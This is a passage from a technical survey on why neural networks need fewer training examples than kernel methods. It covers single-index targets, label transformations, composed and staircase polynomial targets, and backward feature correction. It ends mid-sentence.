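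When the guarantee requires about d^s samples, the network's advantage over a kernel comes from the link's higher degrees. A rotation-invariant kernel needs about d^k samples for every degree k at which the link has appreciable variance, whereas the network needs only enough samples to find the direction from the lowest degree, s, and then fits the other degrees along that direction. If the link is a single Hermite polynomial He_s, both methods need about d^s samples, so the guarantee gives no gap. Showing a gap in that case requires a closer analysis of how gradient descent leaves its starting point.

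### Why one pass over the data costs d^(s−1)

One-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one step per example and never returns to it. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analysed it for a single neuron that has the correct σ and the correct weight length, so only the direction is unknown. With step size δ/d, the alignment m = ⟨w, w*⟩ evolves roughly as

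m_(t+1) = m_t + (δ/d) c m_t^(s−1) + noise,

where c > 0 depends on the link. The power s − 1 is the one in the gradient formula for a wide network. A random start has m of about 1/√d, and the time to reach a constant alignment depends on s:

- For s = 1 the drift is constant, and it takes about d/δ steps.
- For s = 2 the drift is proportional to m, so m grows exponentially and needs about (d/δ) log d steps.
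- For s ≥ 3 the drift at the start is tiny, and the search takes about d^(s/2)/δ steps.

A large δ would shorten the search, but the noise limits it. Each example adds a random error of order δ/d to m, and after T steps these errors add up to about δ√T/d. This has to stay below the initial alignment 1/√d, or the noise will drown the starting signal, so δ can be at most √(d/T). Putting T = d^(s/2)/δ into this condition gives δ ≈ d^(−(s−2)/2) and

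T ≈ d^(s−1).

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that one-pass SGD recovers w* if n exceeds this order by a factor of (log d)². They also proved that it makes no progress if n is below this order and the steps are no larger than this argument allows. For larger step sizes that are only assumed to be bounded, their lower bound is d^(s/2), which is why their discussion of z³ − 3z gives an exponent of 3/2 instead of the theorem's 2. For s = 1, which includes the ReLU neuron, any n that grows faster than d is enough. They start SGD on the half of the sphere where m is positive. For odd s ≥ 3, SGD started on the other half drifts towards m = 0, where the signal vanishes.

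Once m has reached a constant, order d further examples bring it close to 1, whatever s is. So for s ≥ 2, SGD uses almost all the data in the search. In simulations with d = 3,000, SGD received 90 million examples of z³ − 3z, about 10d², and most of each run passed before the alignment became noticeable. Runs that started from m = 0.5 and were given 1.5 million examples converged quickly.

This analysis depends on knowing σ. If the learner's activation h differs from the link g, the drift depends on the products μ_k(g)μ_k(h). If these products have opposite signs at degrees 2 and 4, the alignment may rise to about 0.71 and stay there. When a linear neuron is fitted to z² − 1, the expected loss is flat, so the weight vector moves randomly around the sphere. A wide network with varied biases has many different Hermite coefficients, which makes such a mismatch less likely.

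### Transforming the labels

The rate d^(s−1) applies to methods that use each label only through its correlation with functions of the input. When the initial output is small, the squared-loss gradient on a fresh example is approximately −yσ′(⟨w, x⟩)x, which is linear in y. A learner could instead replace y with T(y), for some function T, and use the transformed labels to look for w*.

The generative exponent s* of a link is the lowest information exponent that any such transformation can achieve. To see when a transformation helps at degree k, write

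E[T(y) He_k(z)] = E[T(y) · E[He_k(z) | y]], where z = ⟨w*, x⟩.

Some T makes this non-zero unless the conditional mean E[He_k(z) | y] is zero for almost every y, so s* is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which that mean is non-zero with positive probability over y. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, credit the definition to a 2024 paper by Damian and colleagues, who also proved a matching lower bound. Any efficient method based on statistical queries needs at least order max(d, d^(s*/2)) examples. Polynomial links have s* = 1, except for even polynomials, which have s* = 2, so the bound is order d for every polynomial of one direction, however high its information exponent.

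The link y = z³ − 3z shows how much transforming the labels can help. Its information exponent is 3, because E[yz] = 0 and E[y(z² − 1)] = 0. Substituting z = 2 cos θ gives y = 2 cos 3θ, so |y| ≤ 2 whenever |z| ≤ 2. When |z| > 2, |y| > 2 and y has the same sign as z. Let T(y) be the sign of y when |y| > 2 and zero otherwise. Then T(y) is the sign of z when |z| > 2 and zero otherwise, and its correlation with z is 0.51. At d = 100, averaging T(y_j)x_j over 10,000 examples gives a direction whose cosine with w* is about 0.98. The best function of the projection of x onto that direction explains 89 per cent of the target's variance, compared with at most 5.8 per cent on average for a rotation-invariant kernel.

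This T came from someone who knew the link. Gradient descent can produce a transformation by itself if it uses the same batch twice, an idea that Chen and colleagues trace to 2024 papers by Dandi, Lee, Arnaboldi and their respective co-authors. Suppose the first step on an example (x, y) changes w to w + ηyσ′(u)x, where u = ⟨w, x⟩. On the same example, the neuron's input is now

u + ηyσ′(u)‖x‖².

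Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size η of 1/d shifts the neuron's input u by yσ′(u), which is of order 1. The second gradient is then yσ′(u + yσ′(u))x, whose expansion contains y², y³ and higher powers. On a fresh example x′, the shift would involve ⟨x, x′⟩, which is only about √d, so the terms nonlinear in y would be negligible.

For y = z³ − 3z, E[y²(z² − 1)] = 36 and E[y³z] = 324. The term in y² therefore has a quadratic part and the term in y³ has a linear part, so the target in the second step has information exponent 1. According to Chen and colleagues, Lee and co-authors proved that a two-layer network trained this way learns any polynomial link from order d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues recover this result with an activation whose derivative is a polynomial with random coefficients, which makes it unlikely that any coefficient the method needs is zero.

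The costs of z³ − 3z for the different methods are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Examples | At d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Gradient flow, shared direction and frozen biases | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| One-pass SGD, correct σ | d² | 10,000 |
| One-pass SGD on a smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 1,000 |
| Two gradient steps on each batch | d | 100 |

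The smoothed loss averages the loss over a neighbourhood of w, and it matches the d^(s/2) lower bound for methods that use labels only through correlations. Judging by the 10d² examples in the simulations, the omitted constants are not small, so the last column shows how the methods rank but not how many examples an experiment would need.

### Links with a high generative exponent

Batch reuse closes the gap only for links with s* ≤ 2. Chen and colleagues use the example

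y = z² exp(−z²),

for which s* = 4. To see why transformations fail, let t = z². Each label value below the maximum comes from two values of t, one below 1 and one above it. The change-of-variables formula gives them probabilities proportional to 1/|1 − t|. The average of t − 1 is then a sum of two terms, one proportional to −1 and the other to +1, so E[z² − 1 | y] = 0 for every y. The odd degrees vanish because the label is the same for z and −z, and the first information appears at degree 4. At d = 100, the statistical-query bound is of order d² = 10,000, one-pass SGD needs about d³ = 1,000,000, and a rotation-invariant kernel needs 100 million just to learn the degree-4 part. Networks retain an advantage over kernels on this link, but order d examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited computing time.

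Chen and colleagues gave the first gradient method for two-layer networks that matches the bound d^(s*/2), up to logarithmic factors, for every s* ≥ 2. It makes three changes to ordinary training. A specially designed random loss function transforms the labels. The activation is the Hermite polynomial of degree s*, which removes lower degrees that carry noise and no signal. Finally, the method averages the gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of each weight vector. The copies share the signal, but their noise mostly cancels because they are nearly orthogonal. This reduces the noise in the averaged gradient by a factor of about d^((s*−1)/2) in mean square.

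In Chen and colleagues' simulations of z² exp(−z²), the number of examples needed for a given alignment grew approximately as d², as the theorem predicts. The method needs about d^((s*+1)/2) copies of each neuron, which is 100,000 at d = 100 and s* = 4, and the designer has to know s* in advance. The result shows that a network trained by gradients can match the bound, but whether ordinary training does so is still open. Chen and colleagues expect that a sufficiently wide random initialisation may make fresh perturbations unnecessary, but they have not proved it.

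Knowing that w* is sparse can also reduce the number of examples needed. If only k of its coordinates are non-zero, with k well below √d, a version of gradient descent that perturbs the weights along sparse directions needs about k^(s*) examples for s* ≥ 2. Sparsity doesn't help a rotation-invariant kernel, because a rotation can turn a sparse direction into a dense one.

### Waves and parities

The periodic function used to prove that a ReLU neuron is hard for random features is also hard for gradient descent. Yehudai and Shamir apply a theorem from Shamir's earlier work to periodic activations on Gaussian inputs. At any fixed w, the gradient is almost the same for every direction of w*, with a variance over directions that is exponentially small in d. Exponentially small noise in the gradients then makes the training path independent of w* for exponentially many steps. This requires the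 neuron to oscillate many times over the typical range of ⟨w*, x⟩. When w* has length 1, sin(⟨w*, x⟩) has a linear coefficient of 0.61 and is easy to learn, but at length 10 the coefficient is 2 × 10⁻²¹. Both functions have information exponent 1, so the exponent alone is a poor guide to difficulty when the weight vector is long.

Parities of uniform ±1 inputs are also hard for networks to learn. In the gradient of the squared loss with respect to any one weight v, the part that depends on the target is −2E[y · ∂f/∂v], an inner product between a fixed function and the parity. The projection lemma, applied to the one-dimensional space that ∂f/∂v spans, bounds the sum of the squared correlations over all parities by 1. For the 27,405 parities of four out of thirty bits, the root-mean-square correlation is therefore at most 0.6 per cent. Sampling noise of relative size 1/√n hides a correlation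 this small until n is in the tens of thousands, which is roughly the bound for kernels.

This does not prove that training fails, since a network can combine weak signals from many weights and amplify them over several steps. But transforming the labels does not help here, because y takes only the values +1 and −1. Every function of y therefore equals a + by for some constants a and b, so the transformed labels have the same correlations as the original ones. For a parity of an unknown subset of all thirty bits, the same bound puts the root-mean-square correlation below 0.004 per cent, which leaves both kernels and gradient descent with very little signal.

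## Theorems on compositions of two functions

To learn a single-index target, a network has to find one direction, which defines a linear function of the input. In a compositional target, the inner function is nonlinear, and the learner observes it only through the outer function. Networks with a second hidden layer can find the inner function under conditions that vary by theorem.

### A simple signal and a small correction

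Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, studied targets of the form

H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x)), with 0 < α < 1.

F turns the input into k numbers, and G turns those k numbers into k others. Both are two-layer networks with smooth activations. The learner is a three-layer residual network (ResNet),

out(x) = A(σ(Wx + b_1) + σ(Uσ(Wx + b_1) + b_2)),

where σ is the ReLU. The first hidden layer feeds the second, and a skip connection also carries its output straight to the final sum. Stochastic gradient descent updates both hidden layers on every example, while the output weights A keep their random initial values.

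The first hidden layer learns F, which is simple and dominates the labels. It can't fit G(F) directly, so it produces F(x) + e(x), where the error e has size about α. The second hidden layer takes this as its input and adds the correction αG. Because G is smooth, αG(F + e) differs from αG(F) by about α times the size of e, or α², so the network's squared error is of order α⁴. A perfect fit of F alone would leave a squared error of order α².

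Training the layers one after the other would not give this result. If the first layer were trained alone and then frozen, its error of size α would remain, and the second layer would have to remove that error using only F(x) + e(x) as input, which may be impossible. When both layers train together, the first can keep adjusting while the second fits the correction. The proof resembles the one for a single neuron. Allen-Zhu and Li show that good weights W* and V* exist near the random start (V is their parametrisation of U), and that the gradient points away from these weights, on average, as long as the squared error is well above α⁴.

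The number of examples is about C²/α⁸, where C measures the size and smoothness of F, not of the composed function G(F). The guarantee holds for every distribution over inputs of length 1, which is rare among results of this kind.

For the lower bound, Allen-Zhu and Li take inputs whose entries are ±1/√d with equal probability. F returns the signs s_1, …, s_k of k unknown entries, and every output of G is their product, so the i-th label is s_i + α s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_k. The ResNet reaches a squared error of order α⁴ with about k²d/α⁸ examples. There are "d choose k" possible products, and a kernel method with at most a thousandth as many examples has a squared error above α²/16 on at least 99 per cent of these targets.

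The projection lemma gives a similar bound. Adding the d coordinate functions to the n functions that the kernel method combines gives a space of dimension at most n + d. This space contains s_i, so only the product is left to fit, and on average the space captures at most a fraction (n + d)/(d choose k) of the product's variance. The same limit applies to linear regression on fixed features. Since that method takes at least as many steps as it has features, Allen-Zhu and Li also obtain a gap in running time.

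For fixed k, the gap is polynomial because the roughly d^k products of k entries suffice as features. The theorem is therefore compatible with Karchmer and Malach's result that polynomially many random features approximate whatever gradient descent learns under every distribution.

### Why the correction has to be small

With α = d^(−0.1) and fixed k, the ResNet needs about d^1.8 examples to reach a squared error of α^3.9, while kernels need on the order of d^k to get well below α². The guarantee shows this advantage only for intermediate α. If α is close to 1, the ResNet's error floor of α⁴ is about the same as α². If α is below about d^(−(k−1)/8), the d/α⁸ examples in the guarantee exceed the d^k that a kernel needs. The separation in error also grows slowly with d, since d^(−0.1) falls to 0.1 only at d = 10^10.

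Apart from its role in the proof, F helps gradient descent get started by identifying the k unknown entries in the hard example one at a time. Without F, the labels would be only a parity of those entries, which gives gradient descent almost no signal.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on inputs of 30 random signs, with 15 outputs. The i-th output of F was the product of the i-th pair of entries, and the correction was ±0.3 times the product of the first eight entries. A method that fits F but misses the correction has an error of 1.35. With 500 examples and all layers trained, the ResNet got below this error, but two- and three-layer fully connected networks and the two kernels derived from networks did not. The kernels' failure is unsurprising, because there are 5.9 million products of eight entries out of thirty. Allen-Zhu and Li then shrank F by multiplying it by a factor β, and left the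 correction at 0.3. Once β fell below about 0.3, the ResNet could no longer learn the correction.

A later paper by the same two authors lowers the error floor further by letting the first layer's error shrink during training. It also extends the method to targets with many levels.

### A polynomial inside a polynomial

In the target q(p(x)), where p has degree k and q has degree r, the composition is the whole signal rather than a small correction. The target has total degree kr, so a rotation-invariant kernel needs about d^(kr) examples to learn it. Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023) proved in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* that a three-layer network needs only about d^k examples, roughly the number of coefficients in p.

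Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and their network computes

t(x) = Σ_i u_i σ_1(⟨v_i, x⟩ + s_i) and f(x) = t(x) + Σ_j c_j max(0, a_j t(x) + b_j),

where σ_1 is a polynomial of degree k. The inner weights v_i and s_i and the weights a_j and b_j stay at their random initial values. Gradient descent first trains u on one set of examples, with every c_j equal to zero, and then trains c on a fresh set.

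In the first stage, the network is t(x), a polynomial of degree at most k. With about d^k neurons, it can represent any such polynomial, so training amounts to fitting the best one to the labels. The labels are q(p(x)), but the best fit is close to a multiple of p.

The explanation starts from the shape of p. Wang and colleagues assume that p is a sum of about d independent terms of similar size, each purely of degree k, scaled so that p has variance 1. By the central limit theorem, p(x) then behaves like a standard normal variable z, and integration by parts gives

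E[p(x) q(p(x))] ≈ E[z q(z)] = E[q′(z)].

Now take another polynomial t of degree at most k that is orthogonal to p. For most such t, the pair (p, t) is close to jointly Gaussian, so t is nearly independent of p and

E[t(x) q(p(x))] ≈ E[t(x)] E[q(p(x))] = 0,

because the labels have mean zero. Among the polynomials of degree k or less, only p correlates noticeably with the labels. The independence is a heuristic. The proof expands q(p(x)) into monomials and shows that the degree-k part of the labels equals E[q′(z)] · p up to an error of order 1/√d, and that the lower degrees contribute no more than that.

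The argument requires E[q′(z)] ≠ 0, meaning q has information exponent 1. Otherwise the degree-k part of the labels is close to zero, so the regression has almost no signal to fit.

### An example in 100 variables

Take d = 100, k = 2 and r = 3, with the inner function used earlier,

p(x) = (x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4 + … + x_99 x_100)/√50 and q(z) = z³.

An exact calculation gives 3.12p as the degree-2 part of p³, compared with the 3p that the normal approximation predicts. p³ has no part of degree 0 or 1, so the best quadratic fit to the labels is an exact multiple of p. This fit accounts for 58 per cent of the variance of p³. The degree-4 part accounts for another 4 per cent, and the degree-6 part for 38 per cent.

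The first stage therefore has to estimate 5,151 coefficients, with the remaining 42 per cent of the variance acting as noise. If that noise were independent of the inputs, the least-squares formula would give an estimate whose correlation with p is 0.98 from 100,000 examples. The best function of this estimate leaves about 7 per cent of the variance of p³ unexplained, or about 0.7 per cent with a million examples. A rotation-invariant kernel with a million examples leaves about 40 per cent unexplained, because the degree-6 part of p³ belongs to a space of 1.6 billion dimensions.

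The second stage needs few examples because its input is one-dimensional. Each fresh example gives a point (t(x_i), y_i) close to the curve y = (t/3.12)³, and the number of examples needed to fit this curve does not grow with d, apart from logarithmic factors. Each stage on its own is a kernel method with a convex loss, but the combination is not a kernel method, because the input to the second stage depends on the labels used in the first. The projection lemma therefore does not limit the combination.

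The method fails if q(z) = z² instead, because the degree-2 part of p(x)² is (‖x‖² − 100)/50. This polynomial is orthogonal to p and contains no information about which variables are multiplied together in p. The theorem excludes this case because E[q′(z)] = 0.

The theorem also requires more than d^k examples to guarantee a small error. With d^(k+3δ) examples, it gives an error of order d^(−δ), for any δ between 0 and 1. At d = 100 and k = 2, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 requires 10⁷ examples if all constants are 1, which is far more than the least-squares estimate but far below 10¹².

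### One gradient step

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, had earlier treated quadratic p, with a single gradient step in place of the full regression. The first layer again stays random, and the middle weights start at zero. After one step, the input to every middle neuron is a multiple of

φ(x) = (1/n) Σ_i y_i K(x_i, x),

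where K is the random-features kernel of the frozen first layer. This looks like a kernel predictor, but the weights are simply y_i/n, without the inverse matrix of kernel ridge regression.

For inputs on the sphere, the average of φ is the sum of c_ℓ P_ℓ f* over all degrees ℓ, where P_ℓ f* is the degree-ℓ part of the target and c_ℓ is at most of order d^(−ℓ). Kernel ridge regression has to undo these factors to fit the whole target, which takes about d^ℓ examples for degree ℓ. The single step does not undo them, so the lowest degree dominates φ. For a target q(xᵀAx) with mean zero, the lowest degree is 2, and the normal approximation again gives a multiple of the inner function for that part. The later stage restores the higher degrees by fitting a function of φ.

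The number of examples needed depends on the noise in φ. If K has a constant part, the average over n examples fluctuates by about 1/√n. This must be smaller than the signal, d^(−2), so n must exceed d⁴. If the activation has no constant or linear part, K is typically only 1/d in size, so the noise is 1/(d√n) and d² examples are enough. The d² result appeared in an April 2025 revision, and later papers still often quote the original d⁴. Wang and colleagues had attributed their d² to the many steps of their first stage, but the revision shows that one step can be enough with a suitable activation.

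For k = 2 and r = 3 the costs are:

| Method | Order of examples | At d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | d⁶ | 10¹² |
| One step, general activation | d⁴ | 10⁸ |
| One step, activation without constant or linear part | d² | 10⁴ |
| Many steps (Wang and colleagues) | d² | 10⁴ |

The one-step bound also contains an error term of order d^(−1/6), even when A spreads evenly over all directions. For targets whose mean square is at most 1, this term is 0.46 at d = 100 and 0.1 at d = 10⁶.

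Nichani and colleagues also compare their network with two-layer networks in which every weight is trainable. For the target max(0, xᵀAx) minus its mean, where half the eigenvalues of A are 1/√d and half are −1/√d, a two-layer network with squared error ε must have a width or a largest weight of at least

exp(C ε^(−1/2) log(dε))

for some constant C > 0. For fixed ε this is only a power of d. It grows faster than every power when ε shrinks with d, for instance like d^(−1/6). As with the single ReLU neuron, the strongest separation needs an accuracy that improves with the dimension.

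### Several quadratic features

A target can also combine several inner functions, as in q(p_1(x), …, p_m(x)). *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (Fu, Nichani and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the inner functions are orthogonal quadratics, m is much smaller than the input dimension d, and q is a polynomial of degree r. Kernel methods need about d^(2r) examples, while a three-layer network needs about d⁴ to find the quadratics and then a number that depends on powers of m but not on d.

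Fu and colleagues require q to have almost no linear part, the opposite of the condition for a single inner function. A linear part would put one combination of the quadratics, such as p_1 + 2p_2, into the degree-2 part of the labels, and the gradient step would recover only that combination. Without a linear part, the lowest informative degree is 4, where the labels contain the products p_i p_j weighted by the average second derivatives of q. The matrix of these averages must be well-conditioned so that every quadratic contributes.

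The middle weights start at random values instead of zero. One gradient step multiplies each of these random vectors by a matrix that averages the labels times products of first-layer outputs, which gives a random combination of the quadratics p_1, …, p_m plus noise. With many neurons, these combinations span all m quadratics. The last stage then fits a polynomial in m variables. The quadratics don't depend on the outer function q, so learning a different q requires repeating only this stage. With m = 3 and r = 4, the last stage needs on the order of 3⁴ = 81 examples, while at d = 100 the first stage needs on the order of 10⁸ and a kernel needs 10¹⁶.

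This result covers p(x)², which the theorem for a single inner function excluded. But p(x)² has degree 4, so a kernel also learns it from about d⁴ examples. The bounds show an advantage for the network only when r ≥ 3. Fu and colleagues argue that d⁴ is close to the best possible with one gradient step, and leave open whether more steps could reduce this to d².

Their error bound includes a term m^(r+2)/d^(1/6), which for m = 3 and r = 4 is below 1 only when d exceeds 10¹⁷. Their simulations suggest that this term is an artefact of the proof. With three quadratics and outer degree 4, the curves of test error for d = 8, 16 and 32 nearly coincided when plotted against log n/log d, where n is the number of examples, and the error was low by n = d⁴. The three curves for random features did not coincide.

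### A number of features that grows with the dimension

The number of inner features can grow with the dimension d. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) studies targets that depend on d^ε unknown directions, with 0 < ε < 1. Each target applies a polynomial of degree k to the input's projection on each direction, sums the results to get one number h, and returns g(h). A three-layer network learns such a target in three steps, and the number of examples each step needs scales with the number of unknowns. It needs about d^(1+ε) examples to find the directions, then about d^(kε) to find h, and then only a slowly growing number to fit g.

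The paper's example uses g = tanh, ε = 1/2 and the polynomial He_2 + He_3. The numbers in brackets are for d = 100, where the target has 10 directions.

| Learner | Degree-2 part | Degree-3 part | Degree-6 part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | d² (10,000) | d³ (1,000,000) | d⁶ (10¹²) |
| Two-layer network | d^1.5 (1,000) | d^1.5 (1,000) | d³ (1,000,000) |
| Three-layer network | d^1.5 (1,000) | d^1.5 (1,000) | d^1.5 (1,000) |

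A two-layer network also learns the directions, but after that it acts as a fixed-feature method in √d variables, so the number of samples it needs grows with the degree of g(h) in those variables. A three-layer network learns h first, so the number of samples it needs no longer depends on the degree of g.

The table gives heuristic counts. The theorem proves the three-layer counts for a training schedule with several special features, described below. It also requires g to have a linear part but no Hermite components of degrees 2 to k, which excludes tanh when k = 3. Dandi and colleagues call this requirement technical and expect that it can be relaxed. They also believe that reusing batches would replace the condition on the information exponent with a weaker one on the generative exponent.

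In this model the features are directions. Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, allow d^ε features that are themselves random polynomials of degree k. A random quadratic form combines them into one number, and a function g gives the label. Instead of gradient descent they use eigenvectors. Let φ(x) be the list of all degree-k Hermite products of the input, of which there are about d^k/k!. The method forms the matrix

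M = (1/n) Σ_i y_i (φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ − I),

up to a constant factor, and takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value as estimates of the features. It then builds the same kind of matrix from these estimated features to find the quadratic form, and finally fits g by one-dimensional kernel regression.

The predicted number of examples needed is d^(k+ε), which is about the number of unknown coefficients. The exponent comes from comparing the sizes of signal and noise in M. The signal has d^ε eigenvalues of size about d^(−ε/2), while the noise has eigenvalues up to about √(d^k/n), so the signal is larger when n exceeds d^(k+ε). For k = 2, ε = 1/2 and g(h) = h, the prediction is 10⁵ examples at d = 100, compared with 10⁸ for a kernel.

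The same comparison suggests why one gradient step needs d⁴ examples for quadratic features. The step multiplies a random vector by a matrix like M, so the result includes noise from all of the roughly d² eigenvalues, not just the largest. This noise has total length of order d²/√n, which is small only when n exceeds d⁴. Extracting eigenvectors suppresses the noise because it amounts to repeating the multiplication many times.

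Tabanelli and colleagues have proved only part of this. The November 2026 version of their paper has two theorems, both for ε between 0 and 1/3. One shows that M, restricted to the true features, matches the true quadratic form once n is well above d^(k+ε). The other shows that the second matrix gives the quadratic form from about d^(2ε) examples if it uses the true features instead of estimated ones. The step between these theorems, that the leading eigenvectors of M recover the space of the true features, is a conjecture, so there is no proof that the whole method learns the target from d^(k+ε) examples.

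The condition ε < 1/3 comes from an error term of order d^(3ε/2)/√d in the approximation of the features by Gaussian variables. Another error term is of order d^(−ε/2). The two are best balanced at ε = 1/4, where both are of order d^(−1/8), and d^(−1/8) falls to 0.1 only at d = 10⁸.

In experiments, however, the eigenvectors recovered the features at far smaller sizes and outside the proved range. At ε = 1/2 and d between 80 and 140, the test error and the overlap with the true features both changed when the number of examples was near d^2.5. At d = 100 with a million examples, ten eigenvalues separated clearly from the rest, one for each feature. Experiments with as many features as input variables (ε = 1) and with g = tanh also agreed with the conjecture.

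### How far this is from ordinary training

In ordinary training, gradient descent updates all layers together, on the same data, for many steps. Most of the theorems above assume a procedure that differs in nearly all of these respects. Nichani et al., Wang et al. and Fu et al. never train the first layer and use separate data for the two training stages. Fu et al. also choose an inner activation with no constant or linear part, to keep out low-degree noise.

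Dandi and colleagues train all three layers, but one after another. They draw a new batch for every step on the first layer and rescale each neuron to length 1. They then reset the second layer and train it with a single large step, multiplied by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. Without that inverse, the second layer would need d^(2kε) examples instead of d^(kε). The eigenvector method of Tabanelli and colleagues uses no gradient descent and relies on Hermite products, which suit Gaussian inputs.

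The ResNet theorem of Allen-Zhu and Li is the closest to practice, because plain stochastic gradient descent updates both hidden layers at once. But the theorem requires the correction to be small, and the error has a floor. The other proofs can separate the layers because they assume Gaussian inputs. When p is a sum of many independent terms, the high-degree part of the labels is nearly orthogonal to everything the inner stage can represent, so the inner stage learns p almost exactly. Under an arbitrary input distribution, the first layer's estimate of F can include part of G(F).

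Simulations suggest that similar learning occurs under training schedules the proofs don't cover. Wang and colleagues trained all of their network's parameters jointly with Adam, a standard optimiser, on a target with a cubic inside a cubic. For d between 16 and 40, the error came close to zero at roughly d³ examples, and the correlation between the intermediate output t(x) and p(x) approached 1. At d = 40 that is 64,000 examples for a polynomial of degree 9. Dandi and colleagues trained a three-layer network with ordinary minibatch backpropagation and argue that it learns by the same reduction in dimension. A proof for joint training would have to track first-layer weights that change while the second layer is still fitting functions of them, an analysis that Nichani and colleagues call "incredibly challenging".

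## Theorems on targets with many levels

When a target has two levels of fixed degree, kernels and networks both need a number of examples that is a power of d, and the kernel's power is higher. Adding levels widens this gap. A target built from L nested quadratics has degree 2^L, and a rotation-invariant kernel needs about d^(2^L) examples to learn it. If L grows with d, however slowly, this number grows faster than any fixed power of d. A network that learned one quadratic at a time would solve L small problems instead.

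### Staircases

The simplest hierarchy has inputs whose d entries are independent random signs, and the target

f*(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, credit these staircase functions to Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors. Take a neuron σ(⟨w, x⟩ + b) with a smooth, curved σ, and start its weights at zero. While the network's output is small, gradient descent moves w_i in proportion to

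E[f*(x) σ′(⟨w, x⟩ + b) x_i].

At the start σ′ is constant, so the expectation is proportional to the coefficient of x_i in f*, and only w_1 moves. Once w_1 is non-zero, σ′ takes one value for x_1 = +1 and another for x_1 = −1, so it equals c_0 + c_1x_1 for some constants c_0 and c_1. The term x_1x_2 in the target then contributes c_1 to the expectation for w_2, so w_2 starts to move, while the expectation for w_3 is still zero. When w_1 and w_2 are both non-zero, σ′ contains a multiple of x_1x_2, and the last term of the target starts to move w_3.

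Without the middle step, the target is x_1 + x_1x_2x_3. The weight w_2 can move only if σ′ contains x_1x_3, which requires w_3 ≠ 0, and w_3 can move only if w_2 ≠ 0. If both start at zero, they stay there. If they start at random values of size 1/√d, w_2 gets a gradient of order 1/√d. If a term adds three new entries at once, as in x_1 + x_1x_2x_3x_4, the gradient falls to order 1/d. A single-index link with information exponent 3 has the same scaling, and one-pass SGD needs about d² examples to learn it, though this count is heuristic. *The merged-staircase property*, by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, makes the idea precise. It shows that a two-layer network outside the lazy regime can learn a function of a few unknown signs from order d examples only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new entry. The condition is also nearly sufficient.

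Including the lower-degree terms x_1 and x_1x_2 in the target does not help a kernel learn x_1x_2x_3. With d = 100 there are 161,700 possible triples, so by the projection lemma any kernel with 10,000 examples captures at most 6.2 per cent of the variance of the degree-three term, averaged over the triples.

### Backward feature correction

The terms of a staircase are orthogonal, so learning one does not distort another. For nested polynomials on Gaussian inputs the levels interfere. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, studied targets of the form

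G*(x) = S_2(x) + α_3 S_3(x) + … + α_L S_L(x).

S_ℓ is a sum of squares of linear combinations of quantities from lower levels. At level 2, these are combinations of the x_i and the x_i² − 1, so S_2 has degree 4. In general, S_ℓ has degree 2^ℓ. The weights decrease, 1 > α_3 > … > α_L, and each is smaller than the one before by a factor of at least a small power of d. Higher levels also contain fewer squares.

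Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difficulty with a target in four variables:

x_1⁴ + x_2⁴ + α[(x_1⁴ + x_3)² + (x_2⁴ + x_4)²].

A layer that can produce only degree-4 polynomials should learn x_1⁴ and x_2⁴, and the layer above should learn the bracket. When the lower layer is trained alone, it instead fits the whole label as closely as it can. For some input distributions the best fit is (x_1² + αx_3²)² + (x_2² + αx_4²)², whose features are wrong by about α, and freezing the layer at this point would make the error permanent.

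Suppose the next layer also trains. As in the ResNet theorem, it can fit the bracket from the faulty features with an output error of only about α². Once the bracket is mostly fitted, the part of the label that could still distort the lower layer has size α² instead of α, and further training reduces the lower layer's error to about α². The next round reduces it to about α³, so with α = 0.1 each round adds roughly one correct digit. In the ResNet theorem, the first layer's features did not improve in this way, so the error could not fall below a certain level.

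For the general target, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that once the first ℓ levels have been fitted as well as they can be, the error in the features at a lower level j is at most of order α_(ℓ+1)/α_j, up to a rotation. Training another level replaces α_(ℓ+1) with the smaller α_(ℓ+2), so the features at every level beneath it improve. Low error alone does not imply correct features, so the proof has to follow the training path to exclude networks that fit the labels with incorrect features.

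Wrong features can even fit a level perfectly. The identity

x_1⁴ + x_2⁴ = (x_1² + 2x_2²)²/5 + (2x_1² − x_2²)²/5

gives a layer with two neurons a second exact solution, but no quadratic function of those two neurons, x_3 and x_4 equals the bracket. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore use many more neurons than the target has. From a random start these learn many different squares (ax_1² + bx_2²)², and three of them are typically enough for the next layer to recover x_1⁴ and x_2⁴.

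By the theorem, a variant of SGD reaches any squared error ε² with time and examples polynomial in d/ε, with probability at least 0.99, for Gaussian inputs and certain mixtures of Gaussians. Unlike plain SGD, this variant starts training the layers one after another, and earlier layers continue to train after later ones start. It also adds penalties that tie a wide copy of each layer to a narrow one, and it initialises each narrow copy with a matrix factorisation. The learner is given the target's wiring, which includes at least one connection that skips levels. A search over possible wirings can supply this information.

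The number of levels must grow more slowly than log log d, which, with natural logarithms, is 2.6 at d = 10⁶ and 5.4 at d = 10¹⁰⁰. This restriction limits the size of the target's values, because a constant κ > 1 in the weight matrices can become κ^(2^L) after L squarings, and this has to stay polynomial in d.

#### The kernel bound

For the lower bound, Allen-Zhu and Li choose targets with one square per level, in which a random set of p = 2^(L−1) input entries determines the linear combinations. The inputs are Gaussian. Their Theorem I.1 says that, for any kernel and any number of examples up to

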